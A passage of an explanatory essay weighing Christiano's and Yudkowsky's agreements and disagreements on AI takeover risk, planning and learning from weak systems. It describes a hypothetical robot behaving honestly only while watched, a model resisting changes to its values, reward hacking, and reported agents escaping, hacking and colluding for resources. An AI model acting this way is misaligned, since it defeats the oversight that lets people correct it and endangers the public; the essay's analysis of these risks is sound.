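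Sam Marks, a commenter, thought both men might be wrong about this. He found it plausible that many commercial uses of AI would depend on solving alignment problems. For example, nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

Marks is probably right that companies will pay for a lot of work on failures their customers notice. A power company that keeps causing blackouts will lose money until it fixes them. But customers would have no reason to complain about the robot that secretly wants copies of itself, because it causes no such trouble until nobody can stop it. Google's experiment suggests a milder version of this problem, because a company that tracked only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse. So commercial pressure weakens agreement 9 for visible failures, but much less for failures that stay hidden while the product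 works.

In agreement 4, Christiano says that many projects intended to help with alignment don't make progress on the key difficulties. He thinks researchers drift towards whatever is most tractable without being too picky about which problems it helps with, and that few of them care much about the long-term future. He thinks relatively few are effectively focused on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk. Yudkowsky is far harsher in lethality 38. He thinks almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He says that putting a billion dollars into the field would produce mostly noise, because the field can't recognise real progress. Christiano's claim about "many" projects allows that some do help, presumably including his own.

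Agreement 19 is that success in other fields may be a poor guide to whether alignment can be solved, because researchers usually pick problems that look just barely within reach. If a field considers 100 problems, chooses the ten most promising and solves eight, its success rate looks like 80%, but that is little evidence about the other 90. People chose alignment because it is important, and Christiano points out that nobody is making sure that the game is "fair" and the problem soluble.

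Alignment may still be soluble, since an important problem can turn out to be easy. Christiano says in his eleventh disagreement that we mostly don't know how hard it is, because society has put very little total effort into it. He doesn't count MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as much evidence that corrigibility can't work, since he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems established research fields routinely solve.

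### Should there be a plan?

According to agreement 18, no current plan for aligning AI has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification. In 2022, Christiano described the approach as learning about the problem if it turns out to be real and improving the methods along the way. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he would much rather start with something that "looks like it could work on paper", though people would still have to adapt it.

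Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in lethalities 42 and 43. He writes that "there's no plan", and that worlds that survive have had a written, public plan for decades by this stage. He adds that key people in those worlds look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. He says he can immediately point out giant holes in every candidate plan in our world.

Christiano rejects this in his twenty-sixth disagreement. He doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and sees no sign that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in practice. This is consistent with agreement 18. Christiano wants a promising first draft because it would save time, and expects people to find many of its faults by trying it. Yudkowsky wants people to look for a plan's faults beforehand, because he thinks the most important one could kill everyone before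 they can revise the plan. Their views on planning depend a lot on how much people can learn before the first critical try.

At least one public plan still looks thin on alignment. Late in 2026, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is meant to publish some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. This is only weak evidence about what Anthropic is doing, because the roadmap covers only some of its priorities and a company can do a lot of research without a public target. But outsiders can't check progress against a goal, or look for holes in it, unless it is published.

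### Working when the odds look bad

In agreement 17, Christiano warns against assuming, when nobody has a good plan, that alignment will turn out to be easy in some convenient way and working on whatever would help in that case. The assumption is tempting because we may be doomed anyway if it is false. But even if alignment does turn out to be easy, he says, you'd probably have guessed the wrong way for it to be easy. He recommends trying to maximise the log odds of success instead.

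The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. A project that doubles the odds always adds the same amount to their logarithm (one bit, in base 2), but how much it raises the probability depends on the starting point. It raises a 1% chance to about 2% and a 50% chance to about 67%.

This matters because an unexpected discovery could greatly raise the chance of success. Suppose one raises it from 1% to 50%. A project that doubles the odds would add only about 1 percentage point before the discovery, but about 17 after it. A scheme that works only under one convenient assumption adds nothing if the lucky break comes from somewhere else. This is what Christiano means when he calls log odds a more general and robust strategy for taking advantage of lucky breaks.

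Yudkowsky had argued for the same thing two months before *AGI Ruin*, when he wrote about dying with dignity. He measured dignity in log odds of survival, so a project could add dignity even if humanity's chances stayed close to zero. He also warned that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent ones, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real.

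*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that post, doesn't dispute the goal of maximising log odds. Its author objects to the framing, which he finds demotivating and depressing and doubts would help him pursue the goal.

Shah's objection to agreement 17 is more substantial. He thinks it is fine to focus on some of the worlds where alignment is fairly easy and make sure those survive. But he considers it a mistake to make totally implausible assumptions when you could work on the worlds you actually expect and add something that might combine with a lucky surprise. Christiano may hold a similar view. His research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he says in his twenty-first disagreement that "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds".

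## Where does the agreement stop, and do other researchers share it?

Someone could accept all nineteen points and think an AI takeover is either fairly unlikely or almost certain. Christiano writes "good chance" where Yudkowsky would write something much stronger, and this wording makes it hard to see how much they disagree.

### How likely is a takeover?

Christiano put the risk of losing control nearer to 20% than to 99.99%. That gap is bigger than it may seem, because 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1, which differ by a factor of about 40,000. Christiano chose the 99.99% figure himself as a contrast and wasn't quoting Yudkowsky.

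A journalist who profiled Yudkowsky in September 2025 recalled that at their first meeting, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, which is odds of 199 to 1, about 800 times Christiano's. In print, Yudkowsky tends to give a condition instead of a number. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position that he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes a similar condition from his 2025 book, "using anything remotely like current techniques".

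This makes the two men's numbers harder to compare, because Christiano's 20% assumes that people will try to prevent a takeover. In 2023 he guessed that without any such effort, the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50%, compared with 15% overall. If nobody ever tried, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, though he doubted that the question was fully coherent. So the numbers differ partly because the two men were answering different questions. But they also disagree, since Christiano said he was unpersuaded that takeover was a very strong default. He had as little sympathy for people confident that the problem would be hard as for people confident that it would be easy.

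The 15% comes from a breakdown he published in April 2023, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

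These outcomes overlap. Takeover can account for at most 22 of the 46 percentage points in the last row, so more than half of that risk comes from something else, such as people misusing new weapons. Christiano's "probability of doom" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. One commenter, who put the last row at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure for it was closer to 20% than to 50%. Christiano also warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure and changed from day to day. That November he put the risk of losing control at 10–20%.

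His estimates for the near future are more alarming. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, Christiano gave a 4% risk of losing control within a year and 15% within three. Two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. This may not be a sharp rise, since 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. In a lecture in Toronto that month, which Wilkins (2026) covered in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he compared the chance of a takeover on the fastest possible path to a coin flip. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would leave people in his audience unable to live normally within a year. This includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so it isn't an estimate of takeover alone.

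Most of the change seems to be about timing. Christiano told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, and that going full speed without precautions would make the risk of takeover significantly more than 10%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply a somewhat over 30% chance that superintelligence leads to takeover. That is higher than his 22% from 2023 but far below Yudkowsky's near certainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, except for the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016.

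### The first critical try

Both men accept that alignment has to work the first time someone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. In the first of his disagreements, Christiano objects that Yudkowsky moves from this to the much stronger claim that we can't learn how to do it from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky doubts whether what works on weak systems will keep working on strong ones.

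The warehouse robot cleans honestly for as long as the staff can stop it, so they can learn little about what a strong version would do from ordinary tests of a weak one.

Christiano would test the robot under other conditions. Developers could build a mock warehouse with slow staff and a camera that is easy to cover, train robots in several different ways, and keep the methods that produce honest robots. They could also study the network's internals to see what it is aiming for. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from toy versions of alignment failures like this, as they do in other kinds of engineering. In his view, having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because companies can go ahead without solving alignment, but it doesn't make the science so much harder.

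Yudkowsky might reply that a robot clever enough to defeat the real staff could recognise the mock warehouse, so it would clean there and cover the camera later. He argues in lethalities 13 and 14 that some problems won't appear naturally until a system is already dangerous, and in lethality 15 that abilities may improve so quickly that many safeguards fail at once. He has since written that people can't solve these problems by "twiddling systems weak enough to be passively safe" and hoping that the good behaviour generalises. He doesn't think a theory worked out on paper would be enough either.

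If AI improves gradually, developers can test systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one and fix what goes wrong before taking the next step. If progress jumps instead, their best evidence will come from a very different system. This is one reason the two men spent so long debating takeoff in 2021. Gradual progress doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a system could hide its motives at every step.

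Christiano's own forecasts have also made it harder to rely on gradual learning. In his board statement, he wrote that six months of fully automated AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Researchers would then have very little time between steps, even if progress were smooth. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. So he partly accepts that today's methods won't carry over, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the acceleration.

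Each side can find some support in the events of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Serious failures can therefore happen while people are still able to study them, as Christiano expected. But these cases can't show whether a fix that works on such agents would also work on one that could defeat everybody. Christiano didn't find them reassuring. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

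Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, takes a position between the two. He shares much of the worry about experiments. In an interview with Reed, he argued that experiments on leading models can only approximate superintelligence "from below", and Resolution plans to supplement them with theory. But when Yudkowsky said in an August 2026 debate that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", Irving signalled strong disagreement (*Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*, gustaf, 2026).

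### What each of them wants done

In late 2023 Christiano argued for responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company states in advance what protections each dangerous ability would require, and stops building more capable models until it has those protections. He thought good policies could greatly reduce the risk, and that a global, enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce it further. But he expected such a pause to be costly and politically difficult, and didn't want it to be the only option.

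By November 2026 he wanted at least a partial pause immediately. According to Constantin, he said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which would take months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival that had stolen its work might race ahead. He admitted that few people share this view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

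Yudkowsky wants a much larger response. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and Bensinger and colleagues write that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky explained the purpose of the halt in a comment on alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's review of Christiano's post. His message to humanity is "back off and augment", meaning that people should make themselves more intelligent before they try again. When someone asked how augmented people would solve alignment, he said they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting success from things that sometimes fail.

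Another reader found this coy. It isn't much of a research plan, but it follows from Yudkowsky's view that today's researchers can't tell a good solution from a bad one. His halt would also last much longer than the pause Christiano wants, because making people significantly more intelligent could take decades, while a company can fix its security in a year. The two men could support the same measures today and later disagree about when to lift them.

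In her review, Kosoy also finds a "missing mood" in Christiano's post. She thinks that humanity's present course isn't remotely sane, and that he should have said so even while arguing about which plan is best. Christiano's uncertainty doesn't reassure her, because she thinks a good future is a narrow target and whatever we don't understand mostly lowers our chances of reaching it. She compares this to rocket design, where something engineers overlook is much more likely to make the rocket blow up than to make it more fuel-efficient. She favors an end to advancing AI capabilities and more use of theory and experiments on existing algorithms.

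Her argument is a good reason for caution, but how much caution depends on how narrow the target is, and that is part of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about. Christiano had meant the nineteen points partly to show his alarm, and the charge about mood would be harder to make now. Gibbs reports that he told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

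### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions of all 43 points in AGI Ruin, speaking for themselves and not for the company. Some of Yudkowsky's points are close to Christiano's agreements, so their answers are also a rough test of how widely other researchers share the common ground:

| Christiano's agreement | Closest point in AGI Ruin | The eight researchers |
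|---|---|---|
| 10: AI won't stall at human level | Lethality 1 | Mostly agreed |
| 11: Very powerful unaligned AI would take control | Lethality 2 | Mostly agreed |
| 14: No reward function is safe to maximise | Lethality 18 | Mostly agreed |
| 15: Training for a reward needn't create that motive | Lethality 16 | Mostly agreed |
| 16: AI learns facts more robustly than niceness | Lethality 21 | Divided |
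| 12: Not building powerful AI is a hard policy problem | Lethality 4 | Divided |
| 4: Many projects miss the key difficulties | Lethality 38 | Divided |
| 18: No current plan is likely to work unmodified | Lethality 42 | Mostly disagreed |

The last row makes them look further from Christiano than they probably were. They rejected Yudkowsky's claim that "there's no plan" because they didn't think a surviving world needed the kind of plan he seemed to have in mind. Christiano rejects that claim too. On lethality 4, one of them thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western AI companies seemed feasible and might be enough to buy time. That is compatible with agreement 12, which is about governments.

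When rating the arguments, the researchers often agreed with one as stated but disagreed about how severe its implications were, and they wished they had collected separate scores for the two. For example, Yudkowsky argues in lethality 26 that learning that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't. One researcher mostly agreed, but added that such a discovery would massively change how AI companies and the rest of the world talked about the risk. On lethality 16, another strongly agreed that an AI doesn't automatically end up with the right motives, but thought Yudkowsky's wording was more false than true, because training towards an objective usually moves a system's goals in that direction.

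Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, seems to have accepted almost all of Christiano's claims in 2022. But in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he denied that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default. He thinks that the arguments make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, including his own, but that none of them is strong enough to make him expect it.

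One of Shah's reasons is that developers currently train AI on tasks that last a week at most. He therefore expects systems to learn to grab reward in the short term rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that would give them a reason to seek power. He also thinks most known examples of models lying and scheming don't resemble a competent AI pursuing such a goal. In one well-known case, a model tried to protect its values from being changed, but Shah says developers had arguably trained it to do that. He accepts that something could still go wrong when AI first becomes able to take over, but he thinks researchers can already work on the underlying problems, such as how to supervise systems more capable than people.

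Wiblin objected that success with current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would probably agree, since he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. Shah also spoke before the incidents of 2026. Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe agents that cheated on tasks, which fits Shah's prediction about short-term reward. They also describe agents that worked together to acquire resources and internet access. That looks more like the behaviour Shah didn't expect, although agents could also want resources just to finish their current task.

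### What is their agreement worth as evidence?

Suppose a competent researcher accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If you start at 50% on a claim, learning that one such researcher accepts it should raise your probability to 67%, and learning that a second reached the same view independently should raise it to 80%. If the second is just repeating the first, your probability should stay at 67%. But if the second is a critic who accepts only 20% of his rival's false claims, and still 80% of the true ones, it should rise to 89%.

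Christiano is a critic of this kind in some ways. He repeatedly accuses Yudkowsky of overconfidence and doesn't treat his intuitions as authoritative. He cites Yudkowsky's failed prediction that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson. So when he accepts one of Yudkowsky's conclusions, he is probably not doing so out of deference.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued with each other so much, often on LessWrong, that they share many concepts and examples. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, in which the AI company Mechanize replies to critics, calls Yudkowsky the "central figure" of the AI safety community. The two could have picked up the same mistaken assumption even where they disagree sharply about a conclusion.

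The forum may also make agreement look more common than it is. Under Christiano's post, one commenter wrote that people who disagree with Yudkowsky are held to a much higher standard before others will listen, so they speak up less. Yudkowsky wondered whether people were keeping quiet until Christiano spoke. Another commenter thought the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear. None of this would have stopped Christiano, but it makes it harder to tell whether people who stayed silent agreed.

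Independence also varies from point to point. Anyone can check agreement 13 against what governments did about COVID, and agreement 10 against AI's progress. Agreements 14 to 16 depend more on arguments the two men had been exchanging for years, so experiments such as Google's on reward hacking are very useful, even when small.

Agreement from people outside this circle would be worth more. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is much more worried about AI, gave more than 50%. They nevertheless agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense in either case. They disagreed about how well such systems would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.
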